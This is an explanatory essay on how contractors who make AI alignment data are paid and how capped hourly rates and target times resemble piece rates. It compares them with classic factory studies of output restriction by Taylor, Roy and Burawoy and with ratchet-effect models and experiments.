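# Piece rates and output restriction in the paid work behind AI alignment data

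## Who makes alignment data and how they are paid

Alignment data is human-made material that AI companies use to teach a model how to behave. It shows which of two answers people prefer, what a good piece of work contains, and when to refuse a request. Much of it comes from contractors and temporary staff at intermediary firms, who often don't know which AI company will use their work. They are paid by the task or for closely measured hours.

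Economists and sociologists have studied this kind of pay in factories for about a century. The classic example is the piece rate, a fixed payment for each finished unit of work, however long it takes. Some workers sped up under piece rates. Others practised output restriction, which means they deliberately produced less than they could, alone or by agreement with the group, often because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned too much. A bad pay scheme left a machine shop with fewer or worse parts, and an AI company with a bad pay scheme trains a model on the smaller or worse set of data it gets.

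### The route of one preference label

The simplest product of this trade is the preference label, a person's judgment of which of two or more model answers is best. In November 2025 Business Insider described contractors on a Meta project whose tasks included ranking one model against another. They came to Meta through Mercor, a data vendor that recruits contractors and sells their labels to AI developers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Surge AI, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 in the same business. Outlier belongs to Scale AI, and DataAnnotation is the platform Surge AI's workers log in to.

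Developers buy labels in bulk. Lambert's textbook on the training method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the purchase from the developer's side. The developer and vendor agree on long instructions that cover many corner cases, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. A small contract, around $500,000, might run for six weeks. The developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. It also wants labels on answers from its own current models, because models write differently and labels on answers from a similar model are more useful in training. Old labels lose value, so developers can't simply stockpile them in a quiet year.

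The work comes in bursts for the people who do it. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Dzieza, 2026), written for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 of them. Vendors call contractors in at short notice, the contractors race for the available tasks, and then everyone waits while the developer checks how the batch affected the model.

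For each task, the contractor reads a conversation and two candidate answers and marks a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early interface had eight points, which rules out ties. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary choice before training on it, which discards most of the detail. Both answers can be wrong, in which case the label records which was less wrong. Because the label holds so little information, the buyer can't tell from it whether the contractor spent ten minutes on the answers or glanced at them.

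Vendors therefore have other workers review the responses, with varying success. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described a reviewer without that expertise marking down a response. Managers often preferred to have the worker do more tasks to raise the worker's average, rather than go through a proper appeal. This account comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union (part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

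The developer uses the labels that survive to train a reward model, a second model that learns from preference labels how to score answers. The main model then writes many new answers, most of which no person looks at. The reward model scores them by extrapolating from the contractors' earlier choices, and training shifts the main model toward answers that score well.

### Rubrics and safety data

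Dzieza reports that the industry worried preference labels were producing chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable. Programming was the exception, because software can check automatically whether code runs. No such test exists for law, finance or advertising, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are checklists for grading model answers.

On one Mercor project, hundreds of people each invented a prompt, wrote the ideal answer and broke that answer into a rubric of criteria, which took several hours per task. Other contractors grade the rubrics, or use them to grade model answers. Some clients want only prompts that the current model fails on, which workers call "stumpers". Finding a stumper adds an unpredictable amount of time to the job, and it takes longer as models improve. One linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but by late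 2025 he was lucky to finish one.

Safety data consists of labels and prompts that teach or test a model's handling of harmful requests. Some contractors write prompts meant to provoke a bad answer, a practice known as red-teaming. Others read the answers and flag violent or otherwise unacceptable ones. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* summarises a lawsuit in which Outlier workers said the company had them write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological safeguards. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that employers had asked 70% of the workers surveyed to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out, but a Telus worker pointed out that refusing such material might leave no tasks at all, so opting out could mean losing income.

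### Forms of pay

Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pays by the piece. A requester posts a price, and a worker accepts or declines it. The Nation reports the common complaint that a $50 assignment might take six hours or sixteen. The worker can't tell from the price whether the assignment will pay $8.33 an hour or $3.13.

Vendors of alignment data usually quote an hourly rate, but many attach a target time, the time a company allows or pays for on one task. A worker at Telus, a vendor whose raters evaluate Google products, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that ten minutes spent on a video with a five-minute target earned five minutes' pay. At Outlier, a contractor who ran past the limit could continue at a reduced rate, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a 2025 investigation with over 50 in-depth interviews.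 On some projects, a contractor who had still not finished when the extra time ran out got nothing for the task.

A former contractor, Steve McKinney, made a similar claim in court. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports that he accused Scale AI of promising $25 to $40 an hour and then reducing or denying pay for work that exceeded the time limits. Scale disputed the claims and denied liability, but agreed to a $12.5 million settlement for workers in California. King & Siegel says the settlement has preliminary court approval, but no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

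Hourly pay with a cap is partly a piece rate. Suppose a vendor offers $30 an hour and pays for at most two hours on a task:

| Hours the worker needs | Pay for the task | Earnings per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | $30 |
| 2 | $60 | $30 |
| 3 | $60 | $20 |
| 4 | $60 | $15 |

A worker with hourly rate *w* who spends time *t* on a task capped at *T* earns *w* × min(*t*, *T*). Up to the cap, each extra minute earns money, as under any hourly wage. Beyond it, she is in effect doing the task for a fixed price of *wT*, so her hourly earnings fall with every extra minute. This piece rate is lopsided, though, because a factory pieceworker who halved his time doubled his hourly earnings, whereas an annotator who halves hers under the cap bills half as many hours and has to hope that another task is waiting. Where a task expires without pay at the limit, the terms are harsher than piecework,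 since a slow pieceworker is still paid when he finishes.

Mercor pays for time recorded by monitoring software, and it also sets target times. Workers who overrun seem to risk losing the project more than being paid less. One contractor told Dzieza that he saw colleagues admit to going over and disappear from the chat channel the next day. Although his hourly pay was nominally uncapped, he switched the tracker off when he ran over and finished the work for free.

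Other pay arrangements are harder to document. Contractors can report their own hours, but Dzieza, AlgorithmWatch, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't describe any vendor that pays on that basis, so it is hard to say how common it is. Vendors can also add bonuses. Dzieza records one at Mercor of several hundred dollars, which rewards recruiting another worker rather than label quality.

The last form of payment is a prize for a successful attack on a model, with nothing for a failed one. The closest documented case is again at Outlier, where a former worker had two hours per task to make a model "break" and earned nothing if it didn't. If the $60 in the example above were paid only for success, and every attempt took the full two hours and half of them failed, the worker would average $15 an hour. She would also carry all the risk that the model had become harder to break since the vendor set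 the price.

### What the work pays

Advertised rates are high. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page on a commercial job board, gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026 and a typical range of $35 to $150, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gave a median advertised rate of $90 for red-teaming and AI safety roles open to US residents, with platform medians from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. The gap between platforms was wider in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI advertised a median of $300 to US residents and Volga Partners $24. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney.

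None of these figures measures earnings, because the advertisements promise a rate but not a number of hours. Uber, which supplies AI training workers to Google, recruited one contractor at $150 an hour and never gave him any hours, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber Google AI training contractors tell of long hours chaotic scheduling*. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, Lora Kelley writes in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or less than three hours' work a day at the $50 to $60 an hour advertised in Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing. Individual earnings surely vary widely, and Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

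Workers mostly report receiving lower rates. Mercor's Meta project paid some contractors $21 an hour and later $16, part of a wider pattern of falling pay and target times. A British contractor who started at Outlier on $15 an hour told AlgorithmWatch that over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Counting both, he earned at most $11.25 an hour. Pay can be even lower outside rich countries. An AFP report covering countries from Kenya to Colombia, which the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*, puts it at generally just a few dollars.

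The most detailed figures for the United States come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. The sample was not random, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. AWU-CWA is also a union that campaigns on behalf of these workers. Respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their jobs included rating search results as well as training chatbots.

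The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Independent contractors had a median of about $21 an hour, and part-time employees $14.60. The gap between the $15 median and the advertised $50 is not evidence of broken promises, because the survey is more than a year older than the job board and covers different workers. Most respondents were employees, many of them in general rating work, while the job board lists many openings for specialists.

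Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker on the median wage and median hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would average $11.76 an hour. About a quarter of respondents were not paid for training (56% among independent contractors), and 53% were not paid for the tests that qualify them for a project. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their hourly pay with waiting time included. Of those, 16 (73%) believed they had fallen below the minimum wage for some period, but the group is too small for this result to carry much weight.

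Sixty-nine percent of respondents also had to meet target times, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

### Quality, diversity and honesty

Complaints about accuracy are about label quality. A preference label is good if a careful and competent reader, with the same instructions and enough time, would make the same choice. Careful readers will disagree on some prompts, and for those prompts quality can only mean that the worker read both answers and applied the instructions.

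That disagreement is worth keeping, so the labels need to be diverse. Diversity is a property of a whole set of labels. A set is diverse if it reflects the range of people whose judgment the developer wants, and if its prompts, criticisms and attacks also vary. Ten thousand careful labels from people who think alike give the reward model little evidence of how other people would judge.

A label is honest if it matches what the vendor sells, which is the worker's own judgment with an accurate record of who made it and how long it took. An honest label may well be wrong if the worker had only five minutes to judge an essay-length answer. A label pasted in from a chatbot is dishonest even if it is correct, because the developer paid for a human opinion.

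## What the classic factory studies found

*Shop Management* (1903), which Frederick Taylor wrote for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gave one of the first detailed accounts of output restriction. Taylor was an engineer who reorganised factories for a living, and he drew on about twenty years of timing people at work. He wanted to end the practice of going slow on purpose, known in shop slang as "soldiering". He distinguished "natural" soldiering, which he put down to ordinary laziness, from "systematic" soldiering, which workers reasoned their way into.

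Taylor's example of natural soldiering is a labourer with a wheelbarrow. The man walked to and from work at three or four miles an hour and pushed a full barrow at a good pace, even uphill, but slowed to one mile an hour when the barrow was empty. He earned the same day wage as a lazier neighbour and, according to Taylor, tired himself out trying to go slowly enough.

Systematic soldiering worried Taylor far more. He wrote that employers have a fixed idea of how much each class of worker should earn in a day, and workers soon learn the figure. They also learn that an employer with proof that a job can be done faster will find a way to get the faster pace for little or no extra money. The best proof is a record of the quickest time anyone has taken, so the workers make sure nobody sets one. Older men teach this to younger ones and pressure anyone greedy enough to ignore it. Rate cutting, which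 means lowering the pay for a task after work on it has begun, reinforces the lesson. According to Taylor, after two or three cuts a man stops seeing the employer's side and resolves to prevent another. Taylor called soldiering deceitful, but by his own account the workers were right about how employers would respond to faster work.

He thought even the best bonus scheme of the day made the problem worse on new jobs. The Towne-Halsey plan paid the ordinary hourly wage for the time a job took, plus a premium, usually a third of the wages saved against the standard time. Taylor imagined two men on 20 cents an hour, Smart and Honest, who each get a new job that takes one hour at full speed. Smart spins his out to four hours and Honest takes an hour and a half, and those times become the standards. When both men later do the job in an hour, they earn:

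- Smart: 20 + (80 − 20) ÷ 3 = 40 cents
- Honest: 20 + (30 − 20) ÷ 3 = 23.3 cents

Smart now makes about 70% more than Honest for the same hour's work, only because he wasted more time at the start. Taylor expected most of the shop to copy Smart.

Taylor's remedy was to stop depending on workers for the information. Management would time each job scientifically and set a task that a first-class man could keep up for years without harm. A man who did the task would earn 30 to 100 percent more than the average for his trade. One way to pay him was the differential piece rate, which set two prices for the same part. Suppose the task is ten pieces a day, and a man earns 30 cents a piece if he completes it without faults and 20 cents a piece if he falls short. He earns $3.00 for ten pieces but $1.80 for nine, so the tenth piece adds $1.20 to his pay. Taylor listed the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia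 among the firms that had used the system.

The weakness of Taylor's method is that workers have to trust the employer not to cut the piece rate. Timing a job with a stopwatch gives the employer a better estimate of how fast the work can go, and so a better basis for a cut. Taylor insisted that the higher pay had to be permanent, but timing a job doesn't oblige an employer to keep paying it.

### Restriction without a union

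In *Restriction of Output Among Unorganized Workers* (1931), the engineer Stanley Mathewson gathered enough cases to show that workers can restrict output without a union. Many American managers thought unions organised the slowdowns. Jean-Michel Chapoulie notes that Mathewson brought up this opinion in order to reject it, in his introduction to *Un sociologue à l'usine* (2006), a French collection of papers by the sociologist Donald Roy. Mathewson's cases are a poor guide to how common restriction was among workers without a union, since he went looking for examples.

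Researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, near Chicago, came across the same thing in a programme that began in 1924 with tests of whether better lighting raised output. Under Elton Mayo, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, they later studied workers' feelings and relations with one another, and from 1930 they observed small groups directly.

The best-known of those groups worked in the Bank Wiring Observation Room. From November 1931 to May 1932, an observer sat with fourteen men who wired, soldered and inspected telephone switching equipment. Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson published the results in *Management and the Worker* (1939). The company paid the men from a shared pool that depended on total output, so most of the gain from one man's extra effort went to other people. The men considered two finished units of equipment a fair day's work, and they enforced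 that standard with ridicule and with "binging", a hard punch on the upper arm. They also held back some of the work they finished on good days and reported it on slower ones, so supervisors saw a steadier output than the real one.

Group pay explains part of this. When everyone shares the proceeds, a slacker costs his workmates money, and the men insulted slackers as "chiselers". But they were also hostile to the rate-buster, a worker who exceeds the group's informal limit on output, even though he seemed to be raising their pay.

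Mayo attributed output restriction to workers' sentiments. According to Chapoulie, he assumed that management was behaving rationally. In Mayo's view, managers kept revising their methods as technology changed, workers couldn't follow the reasoning, and their frustration produced a social code hostile to management, which led them to restrict output. Sociologists who reviewed the work objected that Mayo had left out unions and power, and had treated conflicts of interest as failures of communication.

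The rival view is that the men were protecting their earnings and their jobs. Western Electric had a reputation for never cutting a piece rate, but Roy cites John Mills, a former telephone research engineer who had visited the company and learned how it kept that reputation. If a job turned out to pay more than its grade of labour was supposed to earn, the company had its engineers redesign the job and then set new terms for it as a new job. For the worker, this amounted to a rate cut. The Depression gave the men another reason to make the work last, and in 1932 the company laid off the workers in one of the shops under study.

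Franke (1978) re-examined the whole Hawthorne series and counts the bank wiring study as confirmation that workers used informal groups to hold down the pace. The study can't show why they did so, because nobody varied the pay or the threat of layoffs to see how the men would respond. The economic explanation looks stronger, but it also depends on the group. Any one man might gain by exceeding a ceiling that benefits everyone, so the others have to enforce it, as the bank wiring men did by punching fast workers on the arm.

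### Roy's machine shop

In 1944 Donald Roy, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, took a job as a drill operator in a metalworking plant. He worked there for about eleven months, wrote up each day's events from memory and told neither managers nor workmates that he was studying them. His first paper on the shop, *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), is available in full in French as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (2000).

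The company set a price for each part. An operator's hourly pay was that price times the number of accepted parts he turned in per hour, or 85 cents if that was higher. Operators said they were "making out" when their output alone earned them at least 85 cents an hour.

Roy logged 1,350.9 hours of piecework. His scores, with some of his ten-cent bands merged, fell like this:

| Hourly score | Hours | Share of piecework |
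|---|---|---|
| Not recorded, but below 85 cents | 103.9 | 7.7% |
| 5 to 34 cents | 103.8 | 7.7% |
| 35 to 54 cents | 294.6 | 21.8% |
| 55 to 84 cents | 179.2 | 13.3% |
| 85 cents to $1.14 | 88.6 | 6.6% |
| $1.15 to $1.34 | 579.3 | 42.9% |
| $1.65 to $1.74 | 1.5 | 0.1% |

Roy's hourly earnings were almost always either well below the guarantee or around $1.25. Roger Martin's summary, which dmangus (2012) reposted on a blog under the title of Roy's paper, puts the two clusters at 47% and 24% of hours. Those figures fit Roy's table only if one leaves out the hours without a recorded score. Martin also says operators risked dismissal if they fell below the lower cluster, but Roy's paper contains no such rule, and Roy himself spent more than a hundred recorded hours below it.

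A beginner who gradually improves could produce two clusters, one from before he learned the job and one from after. Roy checked for this by splitting his records at the end of February. He reached the guarantee in 28% of piecework hours in the first period and 66% in the second, but both clusters appeared in both periods and the upper one stayed in the same place.

He thought operators turned small differences between jobs into large ones. He expected prices set by fallible time-study men to scatter around a middle value, not to divide the jobs into easy and hard. But an operator who finds he can make $1.00 an hour on a job works harder and gets to $1.25. On a job that looks good for only 95 cents, he loses interest, drops to 50 and collects his guaranteed 85. The first job is now "gravy" and the second a "stinker", and the gap between them has grown from 5 cents to 75.

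### Stopping at the ceiling

On gravy jobs, the well-paid ones, workers stopped at an informal ceiling so that the rate would not be cut. Roy called this quota restriction. He learned about the ceiling before he had touched a machine, when he told Jack Starkey, one of the best drill operators, that a personnel clerk had said they averaged $1.25 an hour. Starkey was appalled. He said $1.25 was the most a man could safely turn in, even when he was capable of more. If Starkey turned in pump bodies at $1.50 an hour that night, he said, the Methods Department would come down the next day to retime the job and halve the price, and he would end up working for 85 cents.

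Operators accepted hourly earnings of $1.28 or $1.29, but not $1.30. When Roy turned in $10.50 for an eight-hour day, about $1.31 an hour, Starkey took him aside. Turret-lathe operators, whose guarantee was 90 cents, could go up to $1.35.

Starkey told of two men on different shifts who had raced each other on the same machine until they reached $1.65 an hour. The company halved the price and kept them on the job because nobody else would take it. Another veteran had seen the price of a part drop from $35 to $19.50 a hundred. The Methods Department usually used a small change to the tooling as an excuse for such cuts. Roy heard most of these stories second-hand and was careful about them. Men who talk about rate cuts while holding to a ceiling may have other reasons for holding to it. To find out, he wrote, someone would have to reduce the fear of cuts and watch what happened to output.

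His figures for the time lost were more reliable. Once he was quick enough, he finished the day's quota early, set aside a few extra parts for the next day and sat around talking. On one April shift he made 43 pieces in four hours and did nothing for the rest of the evening, which didn't seem to bother any of the bosses. From March to August his idle time averaged 1.39 hours in every eight he spent on quota jobs, and by August it had risen to just over two hours.

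Roy also estimated what he could have produced. An operator who stops at $1.25 an hour on a job that could bring in *r* dollars an hour wastes 1 − 1.25/*r* of his time, which is half the shift if *r* is $2.50. Roy identified twenty jobs on which he could have beaten $1.30, and estimated that he wasted 286 of the 786.5 hours he spent on them, or 36%. Without a ceiling, he estimated, he would have averaged $2.01 an hour.

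That second estimate needs some discounting because Roy based it on his best tested speeds, and some tests were short. For one part he used $2.55 an hour, which he had managed for a single hour, but his full-day average was $2.04. He still thought the total was too low, because he would have kept improving and better operators would have set a faster pace. The $2.01 also assumes that the company would have left the prices alone, which the operators doubted.

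### Giving up on bad jobs

On stinkers, the operators practised goldbricking, which means working slowly on badly paid jobs and settling for the guaranteed wage. The pay rule gave them little reason to work faster. An operator who doubled his output, raising his score from 40 cents to 80, earned nothing extra, and one who reached 95 cents earned only a dime more than if he had done as little as possible. The operators seemed to think effort became worthwhile at a dollar, and the best of them slacked on stinkers as readily as anyone.

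Sometimes the workers went even slower than they would have out of indifference, to bargain for a higher price. Starkey and the men who followed him on the night shift fought for at least nine months over the price of a part called a hinge base, which paid 23 cents. They turned in two or three an hour and said they would continue until the price improved. In August 1945 it rose to 28 cents and then to 31, but they held out for 35. Al McCann, the night man by then, estimated that each piece took him 16 minutes at full effort, so the most he could make at 31 cents was $1.16 an hour.

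A few weeks later, McCann got tired of it. He turned the machine speed up from 95 to 130 and found he could complete a full day's quota in six hours, earning $1.65 for each hour he worked. By Roy's calculation, the slowdown had wasted three and a half hours of every eight. McCann had been telling the company that the job was worse than it was, and had apparently believed it himself, because he had badly underestimated his own top speed. The company did not get the full benefit of his discovery, since he idled for the two hours left after he finished the quota.

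Operators worked slowest on jobs the company had not yet priced. They earned a flat rate while management gathered the figures for a price, and high output would have counted against them. Roy turned in 64 gears on one such day, after two colleagues advised him to take his time. The next day the job was priced at $7.95 a hundred, and he made 150 in seven and a half hours. Taylor's Smart had done much the same thing. Forty years of time study had evidently not removed the incentive to hold back, which economists later modelled as the ratchet effect, in which workers limit their output because high output now would bring harder targets or lower rates later.

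### The men who broke the ceiling

Some workers, known as rate-busters, produced more than the ceiling their workmates kept to. Melville Dalton, who had written a 1946 paper on restriction with Roy and Orvis Collins, studied them in *The Industrial "Rate-Buster"* (1948). He portrayed them as loners who took little part in the shop's social life and had often grown up on farms or in lower-middle-class homes. The men who kept to the ceiling came more often from urban working-class families and cared more about what their workmates thought of them.

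This fits the way groups enforced their output ceilings, since shunning works poorly on a man who never wanted the group's company. But Dalton was describing a handful of men, and we can't use a portrait like his to separate upbringing from temperament, or to tell whether a man was isolated before he started breaking rates or because of it.

The hostility to rate-busters is easier to explain. Even Taylor, who opposed output restriction, conceded that a new record raised one man's wages for a while and left everyone who came after him working harder for the same pay.

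### Why they worked so hard

In July 1974 another Chicago doctoral student, Michael Burawoy, started as a machine operator in the engine division of a company he called Allied. The shop reminded him of Roy's, and as he read Roy's thesis he recognised the railway line, the town and the number of his own union local. Allied had bought the company Roy worked for, so in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) Burawoy could compare the factory with Roy's account of it from thirty years earlier.

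Operators were still trying to make out. Incentive pay began above 100 percent of the standard, and each man had his own target. According to a passage from the book quoted in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), some were content with 125 percent while others were "in a foul mood unless they achieve 140 percent", the ceiling everyone recognised. The informal limit in Roy's study had been close to this, at $1.25, or 147 percent of an 85-cent guarantee.

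Burawoy was struck by how much workers produced, at some risk to their health, for a company they had no special love for. Threats couldn't explain their effort, because the plant was unionised and guaranteed a minimum wage. He thought sociologists had been wrong to focus on why workers didn't produce more, as Roy had, like Taylor and Mayo. In an interview with Social Science Space, *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he said management in such places had to organise workers' consent to hard work, where it could once have relied on coercion.

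His answer was that making out had become a game. It was uncertain enough to be interesting, it made the hours pass, and it let men show each other their skill. With the guarantee, losing was annoying rather than ruinous. While a man was working out how to reach 125 percent by the end of the shift, he accepted the standard and the company's right to set it.

Roy's notes partly support this. One operator told him he liked a job he could throw himself into. Roy found that a deliberately slow shift left his legs aching, and McCann abandoned the hinge-base dispute largely because he could not stand dawdling all evening.

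Roy compared his shop's output with the fastest pace he could manage and found a great deal of wasted time, while Burawoy compared effort in his shop with the least an operator could get away with and found that people worked remarkably hard. Both findings could be true of the same operator on the same shift. Roy's clusters suggest that the game could motivate effort only within limits. Operators stopped at the quota even when that left them bored for hours, and they wouldn't play at all when the piece price was too low. The game probably explains some of the effort between those points, but which jobs were worth playing depended on the money.

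### How far one factory can take the argument

The two richest studies in this literature come from a single plant, which Roy observed under unusual wartime conditions. Chapoulie thinks Roy paid too little attention to this. The plant had grown from about 750 workers in 1939 to 4,000 in 1944, and labour was so short that it hardly ever fired anyone. When one man wanted to be fired, the company transferred him to another department instead. Wartime rules limited pay rises and made it hard to change employers, and the unions had promised not to strike. Roy's evening shift also had fewer supervisors. Each of these conditions made restricting output safer or more tempting. A contractor whom a data vendor can drop overnight is in nearly the opposite position.

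Most of Roy's figures also describe his own output. He considered himself roughly average, with four men on his shift clearly better and seven worse, and noted that the day man on his drill produced about as much as he did. These comparisons make the overall pattern more credible, but they do much less to support the exact percentages.

Tom Lupton spent six months as a worker in each of two British factories in 1955 and 1956. According to Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic management texts, he worried that earlier researchers had treated management's goals as beyond question. Workers at the electrical transformer plant controlled their output and earnings together, but he found no such collective control at the garment factory, which also had incentive pay. So a piece rate alone doesn't lead workers to set a shared limit on output. They also need enough contact and solidarity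 to agree on one and enforce it.

Chapoulie thinks Roy's detailed findings don't transfer directly to workers in other periods, but that the variety of ways workers resist does. He points to the historian Aimée Moutet, who found many of the same practices in French engineering works between the world wars.

### Why factories gave up piecework

Meanwhile, piecework was becoming less common in American factories. Norma Carlson's *Time rates tighten their grip on manufacturing industries* brought together the federal wage surveys. In 1947, about 30 percent of production workers in 56 manufacturing industries were on incentive pay, which includes piece rates and production bonuses. In a survey of factories in metropolitan areas, the figure was 26 percent in the early 1960s and 20 percent by 1968–70. Across 37 industries that Carlson compared over time, the median share of workers on time rates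 rose from 75 percent in 1961–68 to 82 percent in 1973–80. The samples differ, so the figures don't form one continuous series, but they all indicate a shift from incentive pay to time rates.

Machines were a large part of the reason. A piece rate is pointless when the worker has little control over output, and in oil refining and cigarette making the equipment set the pace. In meatpacking, the share of workers on incentive pay fell from 34 percent to 10 percent, partly because the major producers opened new plants that paid time rates. Changes in beef cutting also contributed, as a few new producers put carcasses on a conveyor, had each worker make a few cuts as the meat went by, and paid nearly all of these workers by time.

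Piece rates were also expensive to run. Somebody had to time every job, allow for breakdowns and late materials, and settle disputes. If the product or method changed, all the standards had to be revised, or workers could end up earning a lot for little effort. Small shops with short, varied production runs often never adopted piece rates. In the glass container industry, the major producers and two unions agreed in the late 1960s that the plans had become too cumbersome, and moved many workers to hourly pay in exchange for a general pay rise. The share of the industry's workers paid by time rose from 62 to 88 percent.

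The decline was uneven. In basic steel, the share of workers on incentives rose from 66 to 80 percent after arbitrators ordered the big companies to extend incentive pay. Makers of men's shirts still had 78 percent of their workers on incentives, because a sewing-machine operator controls her own speed and her employer can count what she makes.

The older studies also contain hints about what happens to aspects of the work that aren't counted. Taylor noticed that contractors who ran part of a factory for a fixed price wore out its machine tools, because their profit depended on volume and not on upkeep. During the hinge-base dispute, Starkey warned the Methods Department that without a better price he would make out all right, but every piece would be scrap. That threat had limited force in a machine shop, because inspectors could measure a part against its tolerance and refuse to credit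 a bad one. The piece rate therefore covered quality as well as quantity.

Work is much harder to pay for by the piece when there is no equivalent of the inspector's gauge. The employer has to either pay someone to judge each item, which may take nearly as long as making it, or pay by the count without checking quality. An hourly wage doesn't reward rushing, but Carlson notes that it relies heavily on supervisors to maintain both quantity and quality. Her surveys record how plants paid their workers, so they can't show how many managers dropped piece rates because of quality and how many because a machine had begun to set the pace.

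## How rates are set and cut, and why that can reward working slowly

The ratchet effect that slowed Roy's machinists on unpriced jobs arises because an employer setting a piece rate has to guess how long the job will take. The employer learns this mostly by watching how much workers produce, so a fast worker risks a lower rate if nothing prevents a cut.

Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, modelled the problem formally, starting from the failed piece-rate schemes of the turn of the twentieth century. In the model, only the worker knows how difficult the job is, and the firm can't see how hard the worker is trying, so it can't tell whether low output means a difficult job or an idle worker. Gibbons showed that if neither side can commit to its future behaviour, no pay scheme, piece-rate or otherwise, can stop the worker from restricting output.

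A firm could presumably pay workers to reveal how fast they can work, but only if the workers can promise to stay or the firm can promise not to cut the rate. It could offer a bonus for fast work in the first month, large enough to make up for the lower rate afterwards. Without either promise, a worker who finds the job hard could strain for a month, collect the bonus and quit before the lower rate began.

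Employers can get round a promise about the rate fairly easily. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, list several methods from earlier work: putting new workers on the job at a lower rate, moving the existing workers to a different job, or reclassifying the job and setting a new rate. Western Electric's practice of redesigning jobs that paid too well is another such method.

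### When holding back pays

In an invented example, a task pays $60 and a practised worker can do it in 1.25 hours. The vendor reviews the price after every 40 working hours. If the average time per task has fallen below 1.6 hours, the vendor cuts the price to $37.50 a task from then on.

At full speed, workers earn $48 an hour in the first period and $30 an hour in every later one. If they all keep to 1.6 hours per piece, the price stays at $60 and they earn $37.50 an hour in every period.

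| Periods worked | Total earned at full speed | Total earned holding to 1.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,920 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $3,120 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $4,320 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $5,520 | $6,000 |

Restriction pays from the third period on. On a project that might end at any time, the answer depends on the odds. If *p* is the chance that another period follows the current one, holding back pays on average when

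37.5 ÷ (1 − *p*) > 48 + 30*p* ÷ (1 − *p*),

which works out to *p* above about 0.58. Contractors who think the project is more likely than not to vanish next week should work as fast as they can and take the $48.

These calculations assume that all workers change speed together. Suppose there are 5,000 workers, all taking 1.6 hours per task, and one of them speeds up to 1.25. If everyone does the same number of tasks, the average falls by 0.35 ÷ 5,000 hours, or about a quarter of a second. If the average were a little above the line, at 1.62 hours, about 270 people would have to work at full speed before the price fell. A lone fast worker therefore earns $48 an hour for as long as the others hold back. If the others don't hold back, the price is cut anyway, and a lone slow worker has given up $10.50 an hour in the first period without preventing the cut.

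Each worker does better by working fast, whatever the others do, so a large workforce will restrict output only if the group enforces a norm, as it did in the bank wiring room. Cardella and Depew repeat one of Mathewson's cases, in which a man fitting brass plates in a woodworking plant found he could easily beat the customary number. His workmates warned him that if the boss noticed, the whole group would have to match him and the rates would fall. Cardella and Depew recommend Levine's (1992) review of such accounts, which linked output restriction to conformism, the wish to behave like one's workmates.

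### Stuffing envelopes in Texas

Outsiders can rarely tell how much workers in a real factory could have produced. To avoid this problem, Cardella and Depew set up a small workplace at Texas Tech University, where participants stuffed and sealed fundraising letters that the alumni association then mailed. Each person worked in a screened-off booth for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents a letter in the first period.

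One group of 42 people kept the 20-cent rate in both periods regardless of their output. They averaged 34.6 letters in the first period, with individuals ranging from 17 to 54. This showed the experimenters how much people could do when they had no reason to hold back. The experimenters then set a threshold of 29 letters, which about three-quarters of people could beat.

In the individual condition, anyone who made more than 29 letters earned only 10 cents per letter in the second period. In the group condition, people worked in groups of seven, and all seven got the lower rate if four or more of them made more than 29. Other groups worked under the same rule but first had three minutes to talk while the experimenter was out of the room.

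| What the second-period rate depended on | People | Average letters, first period | Made 29 or fewer | Stopped at 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the rate was fixed | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| The person's own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| The group's output, no talking | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| The group's output, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

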